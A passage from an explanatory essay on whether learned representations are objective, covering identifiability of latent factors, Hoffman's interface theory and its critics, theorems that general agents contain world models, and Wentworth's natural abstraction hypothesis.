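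Bennett blames the separation between AIXI's mind and its world, with the reference machine as an interpreter between them. He proposes to treat the universe as the only machine, and the agent's mind and body as part of what runs on it. The agent would then keep the rule that excludes least, which is also the advice in *Why Is Anything Conscious?*. Bennett calls the resulting measure objective, but the rules use a finite vocabulary that represents the agent's own sensory and motor machinery, so an agent with a different body would have a different vocabulary. His proposal replaces an arbitrary choice of machine with a dependence on the body, as the moderate claim would lead us to expect.

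### Factors that a rotation disguises

Scientists and machine-learning researchers often assume that a few hidden factors, or latent variables, produce the many numbers they observe. For example, a factory might have one dial for the height of its boxes and another for the width. Let *h* and *w* be a box's height and width, measured in standard deviations above or below the average. Suppose that both follow the standard bell curve and that knowing one doesn't help predict the other. A network has to use photographs of the boxes to discover what varies.

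It could also describe each box by its size and its squatness:

$$u = \frac{h + w}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v = \frac{w - h}{\sqrt{2}}$$

These formulas rotate the axes by 45 degrees. A box with *h* = 0.2 and *w* = 1.4 has *u* ≈ 1.13 and *v* ≈ 0.85. How common a combination of height and width is depends only on $h^2 + w^2$, because the joint density is

$$p(h,w) = \frac{1}{2\pi}\,e^{-(h^2+w^2)/2}$$

and a little algebra gives $u^2 + v^2 = h^2 + w^2$. (For this box, both sums are 2.) The density of *u* and *v* therefore has exactly the same form. Size and squatness are also independent and also follow the standard bell curve. The photographs would be the same if the factory had one dial for size and another for squatness, so a million more of them wouldn't reveal which dials it has.

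Gaussian variables, which follow the bell curve, are a special case if the learner considers only linear combinations such as *u* and *v*. If *h* and *w* were spread evenly over a square, rotating them would produce a diamond, in which the rotated variables are no longer independent. Pierre Comon showed in 1994 that independent factors can be recovered from linear mixtures as long as at most one factor is Gaussian.

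Allowing curved transformations removes this advantage. Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen proved in *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (1999) that there are then always infinitely many sets of independent factors. Their construction resembles a doctor's use of a growth chart. Taller children tend to weigh more, but knowing a child's height doesn't help predict whether the child is heavy or light *for that height*, so height and weight-for-height are independent. Weight and height-for-weight are also independent, and nothing in the measurements makes one pair more fundamental than the other.

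Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved a sharper version in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. A representation is disentangled if changing one real factor changes only one number in it. They showed that any set of two or more independent, continuous factors can be re-encoded in infinitely many ways that keep the same distribution but make every number change when one factor changes. For the evenly spread heights and widths, one can convert each value to a bell-curve score, rotate the scores as before and convert the results back. The new values are again spread evenly over the square.

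*A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) emphasizes that no learner can distinguish the true factors from an entangled version of them from observations alone, even with infinite data. It also points out that the theorem doesn't account for structure that real data may have, so some methods might still favour the right factors in practice.

Locatello and colleagues tested this by training more than 12,000 models on seven sets of fairly simple images with known factors. They used six methods designed to find such factors, each with six settings and 50 random starting points. The choice of method accounted for only 37 per cent of the variation in how disentangled the results were. Method and setting together accounted for 59 per cent, and the rest was due to the random starting point. They found no reliable way to pick out the good models without knowing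 the true factors.

The people who made the images also chose which factors counted as the true ones. In one set, shapes vary in horizontal and vertical position. A network that described position along the diagonals instead would score lower, even if it located every shape perfectly.

Both descriptions of a box are accurate, because *h* and *w* can be computed exactly from *u* and *v*, and vice versa, so these theorems mainly concern selection. A representation might also imply that the dials control height and width, which is false if they control size and squatness. No one could detect that mistake from photographs alone, though a visit to the factory would reveal it.

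### What allows recovery

Changing the factory's settings can break the tie. Suppose that somebody makes the widths more variable, so that the variance of *w* rises from 1 to 4, and leaves the heights alone. Height and width are still independent, but the covariance of size and squatness is now

$$\operatorname{Cov}(u,v) = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(w) - \operatorname{Var}(h)}{2} = \frac{4-1}{2} = 1.5$$

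and their correlation is 0.6. A learner that looks for a pair of factors that is independent under both settings will reject size and squatness and find height and width. If both variances had risen to 4, the covariance would have stayed at zero and the learner would be no wiser.

The data still don't determine which factor to put first, whether to measure it in centimetres or inches, or which direction to call positive. Researchers therefore say that the factors are identifiable up to relabelling and rescaling. These remaining choices are harmless because they never mix one factor with another.

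Similar results hold in harder cases. Hyvärinen and Hiroshi Morioka showed in 2016 that, when the factors' variability changes over time, a network can recover information about them from nonlinear mixtures by learning to tell which period each observation comes from. Kartik Ahuja and colleagues proved in *Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (2023) that interventions fixing a hidden factor's value can identify the factors up to relabelling and rescaling, even if the factors influence each other. This requires certain assumptions about how the factors produce the data.

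All such results require the right kind of change. If somebody had made the boxes vary more in size without affecting their squatness, *u* and *v* would have stayed independent while *h* and *w* became correlated, and the same learner would have found size and squatness. When the learner makes the changes itself, what it recovers depends on which changes it can make. An animal that could only inflate the boxes would learn about a different factor from one that could only stretch them sideways. The animal's abilities affect which factor it learns about but not whether it is right, because which quantity changed without the other is still a fact about the boxes.

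Outside the laboratory, a change rarely affects only one factor. A new season changes the light, the plants and people's clothes together, and the learner has no record of which hidden factors changed.

More recently, Patrik Reizinger and colleagues studied networks trained in the ordinary way to sort examples into labelled classes. In *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need to Invert the Data Generating Process* (2025), they proved that such a network recovers the hidden factors up to a linear transformation if the data arise in a certain way and the classes are varied enough. The labels supply information that the observations alone lack, and in most cases people chose the labels. A 45-degree rotation is a linear transformation, so this result would show that the network has captured the information in height and width, but not whether it encodes them separately or as size and squatness.

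Most of these theorems also assume that the learner matches the distribution of the data exactly. Beatrix Nielsen and colleagues relaxed this assumption in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025), for a family of models that includes many language models. They proved that two models can assign nearly the same probabilities and still have very different internal representations, even where an exact match would have guaranteed that the representations were the same up to a linear transformation. The usual measure of closeness, which training reduces, isn't strict enough to guarantee similar representations, but they proposed a stricter one that is. In their experiments on artificial data, wider networks were closer to each other by the stricter measure.

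## Whether selection for success favours accurate representations

Many descriptions can fit a learner's data equally well, but animals and machines also have to succeed at something. Evolution favours animals that find food and escape predators, and training adjusts a model's weights to reduce the loss. Many vision scientists think this pressure makes perception accurate, since an animal that mistakes a tiger for a rabbit will leave fewer descendants. The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman, of the University of California, Irvine, thinks it usually makes perception inaccurate.

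Hoffman compares perception to a computer's desktop. A file's icon may be blue and sit in a corner of the screen, but the file itself is neither blue nor in a corner. The icon is useful because it hides the circuits and voltages that a user would otherwise have to deal with. According to his interface theory of perception, the objects we see, and even space and time, are like icons in that they guide what we do without resembling whatever is really there.

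One of Hoffman's examples is an Australian jewel beetle, *Julodimorpha bakewelli*. The males try to mate with beer bottles whose shiny brown glass resembles a female's wing cases. Hoffman concludes that the beetle's perception relies on a trick that worked where the beetle evolved, not on the truth about females. But Jonathan Cohen has suggested that the beetle may correctly perceive a shiny brown surface and go wrong only in what it does next. This is the old dispute about the frog and the lead pellet, and the beetle example doesn't settle it either. Hoffman's more important evidence comes from simulations and a theorem.

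### Four levels of salt

*Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues, 2022) explains the idea with a frog that lays its eggs in slightly salty pools. The eggs die if the water is too fresh or too salty. Suppose there are four levels of salt, 1 to 4, worth 0, 6, 6 and 0 to the frog. The frog must choose between two pools, each equally likely to have any of the four levels. It has only two percepts, red and green.

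If its percepts follow the quantity of salt, levels 1 and 2 look red and levels 3 and 4 look green. Each colour then covers one good level and one bad one, so the frog earns 3 on average whichever colour it prefers. If its percepts follow the payoff instead, levels 1 and 4 look red and levels 2 and 3 look green. The frog chooses a green pool whenever there is one, and fails only when both pools are red, which happens a quarter of the time. Its average is

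$$\tfrac{3}{4} \times 6 = 4.5$$

Natural selection would favour the second frog, although it can't tell the freshest pool from the saltiest.

### The simulations

Mark, Marion and Hoffman (2010), in *Natural selection and veridical perceptions*, made perceptual strategies of this kind compete. In their simplest game, two agents choose in turn among three territories, each with between 1 and 100 units of food. An agent with the "truth" strategy sees the exact amounts. An agent with the "simple" strategy sees green if the amount is above some boundary and red otherwise. Seeing less takes less time, so the simple agent chooses first. It also uses less energy, because each bit of information takes energy to acquire and the simple agent needs one bit per territory, while the truth agent needs about 6.6.

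The extra bits turn out to be worth rather little. The best boundary for the simple agent is about 58. All three territories then look red with probability 0.58³, and red territories contain 29.5 units on average. Otherwise the agent can take a green one, which contains 79.5 on average, so it expects

$$0.58^3 \times 29.5 + (1 - 0.58^3) \times 79.5 \approx 69.7$$

An agent that always got the best of the three would average about 75.5. Perfect knowledge therefore adds less than six units, even before subtracting the resources needed to acquire it.

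Payoffs determine how fast each strategy spreads. If $x_i$ is the share of the population that uses strategy *i*, $f_i$ its average payoff and $\bar f$ the average for the whole population, the share changes at the rate

$$\dot{x}_i = x_i\,(f_i - \bar f)$$

A strategy that does better than average becomes more common, and one that stays below average dies out. The simple strategy drove the truth strategy to extinction for most boundaries, unless information took very few resources to gather.

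The simple agent's colours still follow the order of the quantities, since every green territory has more food than every red one. Mark and colleagues call a strategy that preserves order in this way critical realist. To test a strategy that doesn't, they used a payoff that peaks at 50 units and falls off on both sides, and compared truth with two strategies that each have three colours. The critical realist has one unbroken band for each colour. The interface strategy can give the same colour to low and high quantities that pay about the same. Before any charge for information, the average payoffs were:

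| Strategy | Against critical realist | Against interface | Against truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical realist | 60.15 | 59.05 | 58.11 |
| Interface | 63.19 | 61.77 | 60.83 |
| Truth | 65.72 | 64.46 | 63.43 |

The truth strategy outcompetes the interface strategy when acquiring information doesn't reduce its payoff. The interface strategy prevails once acquiring information reduces the truth agent's payoff by a little over 4 per cent, or by half a per cent when each territory has thirty resources.

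The two strategies lose for different reasons. Truth loses because perceiving detail it hardly needs reduces its payoff, and it would stop losing if that reduction were small enough. The critical realist has the same reduction as the interface strategy but still loses to it, because each of its three colours must cover an unbroken band. This is why the first frog earned 3 and the second 4.5.

But calling the critical realist's percepts truer is misleading. When the second frog sees green, the salt is always at level 2 or 3. This grouping is unusual, but the percept would be false only if green meant "saltier than red", and nothing in the frog's behaviour suggests that it does. Because the payoffs determine which levels should share a percept, the simulations count against objective selection but not against objective accuracy.

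Mark and colleagues claimed only that natural selection can drive true perception to extinction. Hoffman later made the stronger claim, in *The Interface Theory of Perception*, that true perceptions generically die out when they compete with equally complex ones tuned to fitness.

### The theorem that fitness beats truth

The stronger claim relies on a theorem by Prakash, Stephens and colleagues (2021), in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*. It compares two agents with the same senses, which turn each state of the world *w* into a sensory state *x*. Both agents know how common each state of the world is and how much fitness *f*(*w*) it brings, so each can work out the probability of every *w* given *x*. The "truth" agent picks the single most probable state and values the offer at that state's payoff. The "fitness-only" agent averages over all the states:

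$$F(x) = \sum_w P(w \mid x)\, f(w)$$

Suppose a bird has to choose between a red berry and a purple one. Each colour is compatible with three kinds of berry.

| | Most probable kind (40%) | Second kind (30%) | Third kind (30%) | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | pays 10 | pays 0 | pays 0 | 4 |
| Purple | pays 2 | pays 8 | pays 8 | 5.6 |

The truth agent compares 10 with 2 and eats the red berry, which is worth 4 on average. The fitness-only agent compares 4 with 5.6 and eats the purple one.

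According to the theorem, if we consider all possible payoffs and all possible prior probabilities, the chance that the fitness-only strategy drives the truth strategy to extinction is at least

$$\frac{|X| - 3}{|X| - 1}$$

where |*X*| is the number of sensory states. With five sensory states this is one half, and with 1,001 it is 99.8 per cent.

The proof may be sound, but "truth" is a strange name for the losing strategy. It has the same quality of sensory information as the winning strategy, but loses because it considers only the most probable state of the world. The winning strategy's formula contains *P*(*w* | *x*), which is also information about the world. A defender of Hoffman could reply that an animal needs to store only the number *F*(*x*) for each sensory state and can forget how the world produced it. This works as long as the payoffs stay the same. If they change, the stored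 numbers become useless, while an animal that knows the probabilities can calculate new averages.

The 99.8 per cent also depends on counting all possible payoffs, including ones that vary randomly from one quantity to the next. This resembles Watanabe's equal treatment of all predicates, and it is little evidence about the payoffs that animals actually face. Prakash and colleagues make a better argument when they point out that many real payoffs rise and then fall as a quantity increases, since an animal can die of thirst with too little water or drown in too much.

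They also acknowledge that fitness is a function *f*(*w*, *o*, *s*, *a*) of the world, the organism, its state (such as hungry or full) and the kind of action (such as feeding or mating). The theorem holds the last three fixed. A few of Hoffman's critics have asked what happens when the payoffs can change.

### A second goal

Suppose that the frog also hunts insects that live in saltier water, so that for feeding the four levels pay 0, 0, 6 and 6. The frog knows which goal it has at the moment, but its percepts stay the same. If each goal comes up half the time, its average payoffs are:

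| What the frog can tell apart | Laying eggs | Feeding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 from 3–4 (follows quantity) | 3 | 4.5 | 3.75 |
| 1 and 4 from 2 and 3 (follows the payoff for eggs) | 4.5 | 3 | 3.75 |
| All four levels | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

For eggs and feeding respectively, level 1 yields (0, 0), level 2 yields (6, 0), level 3 yields (6, 6) and level 4 yields (0, 6). All four pairs differ, so a frog that gives two levels the same percept will sometimes choose badly. It must tell all four levels apart to serve both goals fully.

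A frog limited to two percepts gains nothing by switching to the quantities, since the first two rows tie. The second goal makes a third and fourth percept useful, but only if that goal groups the levels differently from the first. If the payoffs for feeding were 6, 0, 0 and 6, the exact opposite of those for laying eggs, the frog could keep its two payoff-tuned percepts and prefer red when hungry.

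Manolo Martínez's *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth* (2019) presents a model with this structure, based on bark beetles, which choose trees by smell and bark colour. In the model, the useful concentration of a certain chemical is around 0.2 (on a scale from 0 to 1) when the bark is dark and around 0.8 when it is light. The beetle's sense of smell can send four different signals and has no information about the bark's colour. Another part of the beetle receives both the signal and information about the colour, and determines the beetle's choice.

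With a single payoff that peaked in the middle of the scale, Martínez had reproduced Hoffman's result: interface signals scored 0.67 and order-preserving ones 0.48. With the two kinds of bark, order-preserving signals scored 0.66 and the best interface signals 0.44. The order-preserving signals won whenever the two payoff peaks were more than about 0.15 apart. Since the smell system can't determine the value of a concentration, it does best to pass on the concentration and leave the evaluation to whatever has the rest of the information.

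Berke and colleagues simulated the evolution of perception. Their agents chose among eleven quantities of a resource and saw each quantity as either red or green. In each of 1,500 generations, a thousand agents made a hundred choices each and left offspring in proportion to their winnings, with occasional mutations. The number of possible tasks ranged from 1 to 2,000, and each task had its own payoffs. Agents always knew the current task but couldn't change which quantities they saw as red or green to suit it. Berke and colleagues defend this restriction by pointing out that visual illusions persist even when we know about them, though they grant that it is controversial whether perception is independent of goals.

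A strategy counted as veridical if its colours formed two unbroken bands. Only about one in a hundred possible strategies meet this condition, so chance favoured the others. In a thousand simulations for each number of tasks, a veridical strategy came to dominate in 8 per cent of runs with one task, 12 per cent with five, more than half with 200 and 97 per cent with 2,000. With two tasks so different that their payoff curves hardly overlapped, a veridical strategy won every time.

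Berke and colleagues conclude that people perceive the world as it is, which goes well beyond what their simulations show. In the most common winning strategy, five neighbouring quantities look red and the other six look green, so a quantity of 1 and a quantity of 5 look the same. The result also depends on the shape of the payoffs. Their payoffs followed smooth curves, so neighbouring quantities had similar payoffs and it made sense to group them in an unbroken band. The interface frog can handle both payoffs of 0, 6, 6, 0 and payoffs of 6, 0, 0, 6, even though the two sets don't overlap. Berke and colleagues acknowledge that payoffs that changed abruptly would remove the advantage, and that an animal with more dimensions of perception than tasks could devote one to each task. They suggest that the interface theory may apply to a dung beetle.

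A changing environment has a similar effect to changing goals. Angelucci and colleagues argue in *Does Evolution Favor Accurate Perception* that when the surroundings vary, information that is useless now can become useful later. An animal that has this information will therefore do better, up to a point, than one that doesn't, even if both use the same number of bits.

### How Hoffman can answer

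Hoffman had considered the case of several goals before these critics wrote. In 2012 he and Manish Singh said there was "no principled reason why" more fitness functions should lead to true perception, and left the question open until someone modelled it. The frog example gives a reason, since each new goal that groups the levels differently makes another confusion harmful. The best percepts therefore preserve more of the differences between levels. This holds only if the frog can sustain the extra percepts, and only for differences that matter to at least one goal.

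*Fact, Fiction, and Fitness*, by Hoffman's group, stresses that human perception evolved in a world of other perceiving organisms as well as physical objects. This makes the relevant facts harder to describe without mentioning minds. But a person can still be wrong about whether a rival is about to attack.

Hoffman's most effective answer is that an animal can tell things apart without perceiving them as they are. The frog with two goals needs four percepts, but these could be four colours in any order, or four smells, and none of them has to resemble an amount of salt. This is correct, so Berke and colleagues haven't refuted his view that experience fails to resemble its causes. Shimon Edelman replies that perception can be truthful about relations even if it isn't truthful about objects, and that evolution should favour this. In the frog's case, two pools look the same exactly when they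 are equally salty, which is a fact about the pools.

### Whether the argument undermines itself

Hoffman's case starts from evolutionary biology, which biologists learned by looking at fossils, animals and instruments. If perception hides reality, it is hard to see why anyone should trust those observations. The Psychonomic Society's commentary *Is Interface Theory a Special Case of Q-morphs or Full-blown Solipsism?* accuses the theory of contradicting itself and of ending in solipsism, the view that one can know only one's own mind. The theory does assume a world outside the perceiver, since the definitions in Mark and colleagues include one, but that assumption doesn't explain how anybody could know about the world. Singh and Prakash's reply with Hoffman, *Exploring the interface theory of perception*, welcomes such criticism as the testing that a young theory needs.

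One defence is that the argument is a reductio, which assumes a view to show that it leads to a contradiction, so the person making it need not believe that view. Prakash and colleagues do state their theorem conditionally, saying that if perception works by estimating the state of the world, then a strategy that skips the estimate does better. But a reductio shows only that its assumptions can't all be true. A reader who accepts the theorem could reject the assumption that payoffs stay fixed, and keep both evolution and accurate perception.

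Hoffman also appeals to an abstract form of Darwinism, in which selection requires only things that copy themselves, vary and differ in success. Its mathematics applies even if frogs and ponds are just icons. This protects the theorem, but applying the theorem to people requires evidence about how our ancestors lived, and all such evidence comes through the senses. The desktop comparison has a similar weakness, since we know that files aren't blue rectangles only because engineers can examine the disk in other ways.

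A weaker version of the theory avoids the objection. An icon hides the disk but must still correspond to something on it, or dragging the icon to the bin wouldn't delete the right file. If percepts correspond to the world in this way, palaeontologists can trust that one fossil lay below another, whatever depth is really like. This version preserves the evidence for evolution, but anyone who adopts it must also accept Edelman's point that perception gets relations right.

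### Agents with long-term goals

The agents in these models make a choice, collect the payoff and start again. They have to tell their options apart, but not predict what will happen several steps later. An agent that carries out long plans might need to know more, but whether it does is an old question in robotics. In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, so a robot that keeps sensing and reacting doesn't need an internal model.

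Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that an agent good enough at many long-term goals can't avoid learning how its environment works. By a world model they mean an estimate of $P_{ss'}(a)$, the probability that taking action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*. (The term is used loosely elsewhere. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people also apply it to video generators and learned simulators.)

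The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent can get from any state to any other, and it always sees exactly which state it is in.
- What happens next depends only on the present state and action, with probabilities that never change.
- A goal is a sequence of up to *n* subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. For example, a maintenance robot may either carry out a series of repairs or go and find an engineer.
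- For every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Given the same history and goal, it always does the same thing.

Nothing in the list concerns how the agent works inside or how it learned. The conclusion is that its behaviour determines an estimate $\hat P_{ss'}(a)$ with an error of at most

$$\left|\hat P_{ss'}(a) - P_{ss'}(a)\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2\,P_{ss'}(a)\,\bigl(1-P_{ss'}(a)\bigr)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

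If the true probability is 0.7, *n* is 101 and the agent is perfect, the error is at most about 0.065. If the agent succeeds only half as often as a perfect one, the limit rises to about 0.092, but longer goals lower it again, to 0.009 when *n* is 10,001. For rare events, the error can still exceed the probability itself. If the true probability is 0.01, a perfect agent with *n* at 101 could be off by 0.014.

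We can extract the estimate by giving the agent either-or goals and observing which option it pursues. Suppose a robot can push a sticky door that opens 70 per cent of the time. We have it push the door ten times and let it choose between two goals, that the door opens at most *k* times or that it opens more than *k* times. We require a different first move for each option, so that we can see which one the robot chose. When *k* is 6, the chance of at most six openings is 35 per cent, so a competent robot chooses "more than six". When *k* is 7, the chance of at most seven is 62 per cent, so it switches. From the switch at seven out of ten, we can infer that the door opens about 70 per cent of the time, without looking inside the robot or watching the door.

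This method fails for short-sighted agents, which care only about the result of their next action. Richens and colleagues proved that no other method would work, because such an agent can be optimal without its behaviour revealing anything about the probabilities. For example, a robot that has one push to open either of two doors will pick the likelier one, whether the chances are 90 and 80 per cent or 20 and 10. Hoffman's foragers are short-sighted too, so his results don't conflict with this theorem.

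Competence at every goal is a severe requirement, so Richens and colleagues also tested agents that don't meet it. They generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions and trained an agent on records of random behaviour in it. At every goal length, the agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee for it. The transition probabilities they recovered from the agent were still fairly accurate on average, and the error shrank roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$, the rate the theorem gives for a more competent agent.

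Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's good regulator theorem of 1970 is often cited as proof of a similar claim, that anything that controls a system must be a model of it. Richens and colleagues object that it proves only that the best controller doesn't act at random. A controller that did the same thing in every state would meet that condition without being a model of the system.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes several of the 2025 assumptions. It covers agents that see only part of the state or act partly at random, and it shows that less general agents already contain enough information to compute a model. The extension to partial observation matters most for animals and robots, which never see everything. Agents that must cope with changed surroundings need to learn more. Richens and Tom Everitt proved in 2024 that an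 agent able to adapt to a large enough range of changes must have learned a causal model, which represents what causes what as well as what happens together.

This strongly supports objective accuracy. The robot's choices match the door's real behaviour because a robot with the wrong probabilities would often choose the wrong option, whatever its opinions or preferences. The theorem does not similarly support objective selection, because it assumes a list of states. The goals it covers can also concern any state on the list, so every difference between states matters to some goal by assumption. An agent with narrower goals could need to represent much less, as with the game-playing program MuZero, whose model predicts only what matters for choosing moves.

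The theorem also doesn't show that the agent uses a model. Richens and colleagues acknowledge this and make no deeper claim about what the agent knows. A robot could choose its moves by looking them up in a huge table that lists the right action for every history and every goal. Anyone could use the same questions to recover the door's 70 per cent probability, although no entry in the table stands for the door. We would then learn the probability from the robot's behaviour without having found any internal state that the robot uses to represent it.

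## Whether different minds must form the same abstractions

The theorem about agents with long-term goals assumes a list of states. Real agents must rely on abstractions, which are summaries such as "door" or "temperature" that leave out most of the detail. John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend), thinks that very different minds will form much the same abstractions because of how the physical world behaves.

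He calls this the natural abstraction hypothesis. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a 2022 interview, he breaks it into three claims: many kinds of mind in our world converge on roughly the same abstractions, people mostly use those abstractions too, and the abstractions mostly come from information that still matters far away. *Natural Abstractions*, a critical review of his work, treats the convergence of minds and the mathematical account of what they converge on as separate hypotheses. This is sensible because minds could converge for some other reason, such as having similar bodies.

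### What survives in a gas

A sealed box holding one mole of gas contains about 6 × 10²³ molecules. Specifying their positions and velocities takes six numbers per molecule, but almost none of these numbers help predict what the gas will do a second later.

The reason is chaos, which Wentworth explains with billiard balls. Each collision roughly doubles any error in an observer's estimate of where a ball is heading. If the error in a ball's position starts at one nanometre and doubles every time, then after *n* collisions it is

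$$2^n \text{ nanometres}$$

After 26 collisions the error comes to 6.7 centimetres, more than the width of a ball. Better instruments help little, because to predict another 26 collisions the observer would have to measure the starting position to within about a hundredth of the width of a proton. A molecule of air collides several billion times a second, so detailed measurements of a gas go out of date almost immediately.

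Collisions don't change the total energy or the number of molecules, and the walls of the box fix the volume. These quantities determine the temperature, and the pressure follows from the gas law:

$$PV = nRT$$

Here *P* is pressure, *V* volume, *n* the amount of gas in moles, *T* the temperature above absolute zero and *R* a constant, 8.314 in standard units. One mole at 300 degrees above absolute zero in a 25-litre box has a pressure of about 100,000 pascals, roughly atmospheric pressure. With three numbers, we can therefore predict nearly as much as we could with 3.6 × 10²⁴. Topos Institute's *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* presents Wentworth's idea with the same two examples, billiards and the gas law.

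Wentworth has a more general result, the telephone theorem, which resembles the party game. Suppose people pass the word "heads" or "tails" down a line, and each of them gets it wrong one time in ten. After *k* people, the chance that the word is still right is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.8)^k$$

After twenty people it is 50.6 per cent, hardly better than guessing. According to the theorem, only information that each further step preserves almost perfectly still matters at a great distance.

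The information that reaches a distant observer can also depend on where the observer is. Daniel Filan, the interviewer, imagined a house with two directional antennas, one broadcasting *The Simpsons* and the other the heart rates of the people inside. Wentworth accepted that the house would have different abstractions in the two directions. Neighbours to the east and west could then give different but correct summaries of the same house.

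### Mediation and redundancy

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) defines the relevant kind of summary. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be two parts of the world, such as the detailed states of the gas at opposite ends of the box, and let Λ be a latent variable. Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions.

Mediation means that the parts are independent given Λ:

$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$$

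Someone who knows Λ learns nothing more about one end of the box by examining the other. Redundancy means that each part on its own is enough to recover Λ:

$$H(\Lambda \mid X_1) = 0, \qquad H(\Lambda \mid X_2) = 0$$

*H* is entropy, a measure of remaining uncertainty. One bit is the uncertainty about a single flip of a fair coin. The conditions hold only approximately in practice, so Wentworth and Lorell allow a small error in each. Temperature nearly meets both, because a thermometer gives the same reading at either end, and the molecules at one end carry almost no other information about those at the other.

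The worked example is a coin whose bias, or chance of landing heads, is unknown and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Carol flips the coin in two batches of 1,000. She has several ways to summarize what the batches have in common.

| Summary | Are the batches independent given it? | Can she recover it from either batch? |
|---|---|---|
| the coin's bias | yes | approximately |
| the side that won in batch one | no | nearly always |
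| the full record of batch one | yes | no |

Only the coin's bias comes close to meeting both conditions. The majority side leaves out information, because we should expect more heads in the second thousand flips if the first thousand had 900 heads than if they had 510, even though heads is the majority in either case. The full record includes too much, because nobody could work out the order of the first thousand flips from the second thousand.

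We can quantify "nearly always". A batch of 1,000 flips reveals the bias to within about three percentage points, so the two batches are likely to give different winners only if the bias is between about 0.47 and 0.53. The bias falls in that range 6 per cent of the time, and the winner is then uncertain by about one bit, so the average uncertainty is roughly 0.06 bits. Wentworth and Lorell's exact calculation gives 0.058.

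### When two agents can translate

Under these definitions, any variable that makes the parts independent also determines any variable that each part reveals. To prove this when both conditions hold exactly, suppose that Λ makes $X_1$ and $X_2$ independent and that we can compute Λ′ from either part. Given Λ, the value of Λ′ computed from $X_1$ must then be independent of the value computed from $X_2$. But the two values are always equal, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it has just one possible value, so Λ determines Λ′. By the approximate version of this result, someone who knows the bias of Carol's coin has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side won.

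Wentworth and Lorell apply this to two agents, Alice and Bob, who have learned different models of the same environment. They assume that:

- Alice and Bob give the same probabilities for everything they could observe about $X_1$ and $X_2$.
- They agree on how to divide what they observe into $X_1$ and $X_2$.
- Each agent's latent variables fully explain how $X_1$ and $X_2$ are related, so the two parts are independent given those variables.

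Under these assumptions, Alice can be sure that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, whatever variables he uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent. A weaker condition would not be enough, because Bob could use the full record of either batch as his latent variable, since each record makes the batches independent. Alice's variable must therefore satisfy redundancy, meaning that it can be recovered from each batch alone.

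If both agents use natural latents, each can translate the other's latents into its own. Alice might describe the coin's bias as a 75 per cent chance of heads, while Bob describes it as odds of three to one in favour of heads. Neither description is more correct, and converting between them loses no information.

Natural latents don't always exist. Suppose two weather stations each report rain on half of all days and disagree on one day in ten. The only variables that each report determines with certainty on its own are constants, which can't explain why the stations usually agree. If we use the first station's report as an approximate natural latent, the second station's report leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty about it, nearly half of the original one bit.

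The theorem also concerns what agents could translate, not what they will represent. Wentworth and Lorell suggest two plausible reasons to expect minds to use natural latents, though neither is part of the proof. The first is that a mind with little room to store information should favour the smallest variable that still links one part of the world to another. The second is that a mind that can't rely on any single input should favour what many inputs reveal.

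Wentworth also points to how children learn words. There are $2^{2^{1{,}000{,}000}}$ ways to sort all possible million-bit images into apples and everything else, yet a baby learns the word "apple" from one or two examples. Babies must therefore start with a strong sense of which groupings are likely to have names, the sort of bias Mitchell said every learner needs. But babies have similar brains, eyes and parents, so their success doesn't show how much of this shared bias comes from apples themselves.

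### What an observer can sense

The observer seems to play no part in the gas example. Soto (2024) questioned this in *Natural abstractions are observer-dependent*, asking Wentworth why pressure would be a natural abstraction for someone who cares only about the position of a single molecule.

Wentworth replied that wanting to track the molecule doesn't make it possible. Because the gas is chaotic, ordinary observations can't predict the molecule's position far in the future any better than the gas's pressure, temperature and volume can. Observers can choose what to keep only from the details their senses supply.

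Soto inferred that an observer with different senses might need different summaries, and Wentworth, the leading defender of natural abstractions, agreed. Wentworth thereby concedes part of the moderate transjective claim, since an agent's sensors are part of its body.

Wentworth responds that a sufficiently general agent doesn't stay within its original senses. He compares life to a board game in which players find out late how to win. Until then, it makes sense for them to gather resources, information and tools that would be useful under many possible rules. An agent in this position has reason to learn many abstractions and pick up new ones as needed. In Soto's version of the argument, people can't see infrared light, but they can build a thermal camera and then think about heat patterns almost as if they saw them. Wentworth claims that people could learn basically any natural abstraction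 if they had to.

The argument is persuasive about what such agents can learn. It extends the example of the frog with two goals, which needed to distinguish more levels of salt than a frog with one goal. But two agents who could each learn any abstraction may still use different ones at a given time. For example, a botanist and a carpenter can learn each other's ways of classifying trees, but the carpenter still sorts them by how the timber splits.

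Whales are another example. Wentworth thinks of categories as clusters of similar things, and a whale lies at the edge of both the fish cluster and the mammal cluster. He says it is better to group whales with fish when studying body shape, and with mammals when studying metabolism or genes. Both clusters exist, but the biologist's question determines which one to use.

Soto considers removing the observer by counting an abstraction as natural if it is a good summary for most observers. This would require deciding how much weight to give each kind of observer, much like choosing a reference machine for a universal prior. If observers differed greatly, the average would be of little use to any of them. Soto therefore thinks the important question is how much observers' abstractions converge in practice.

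### Coarse-graining and theories tied to scales

Margot Stakenborg, whose background is in theoretical physics and the philosophy of physics, raises a different objection in *An ontology of representations*, a 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. She accepts the mathematics of natural latents but doubts that reality has one set of important variables that will generally meet the two conditions. She thinks even the gas example doesn't support this idea.

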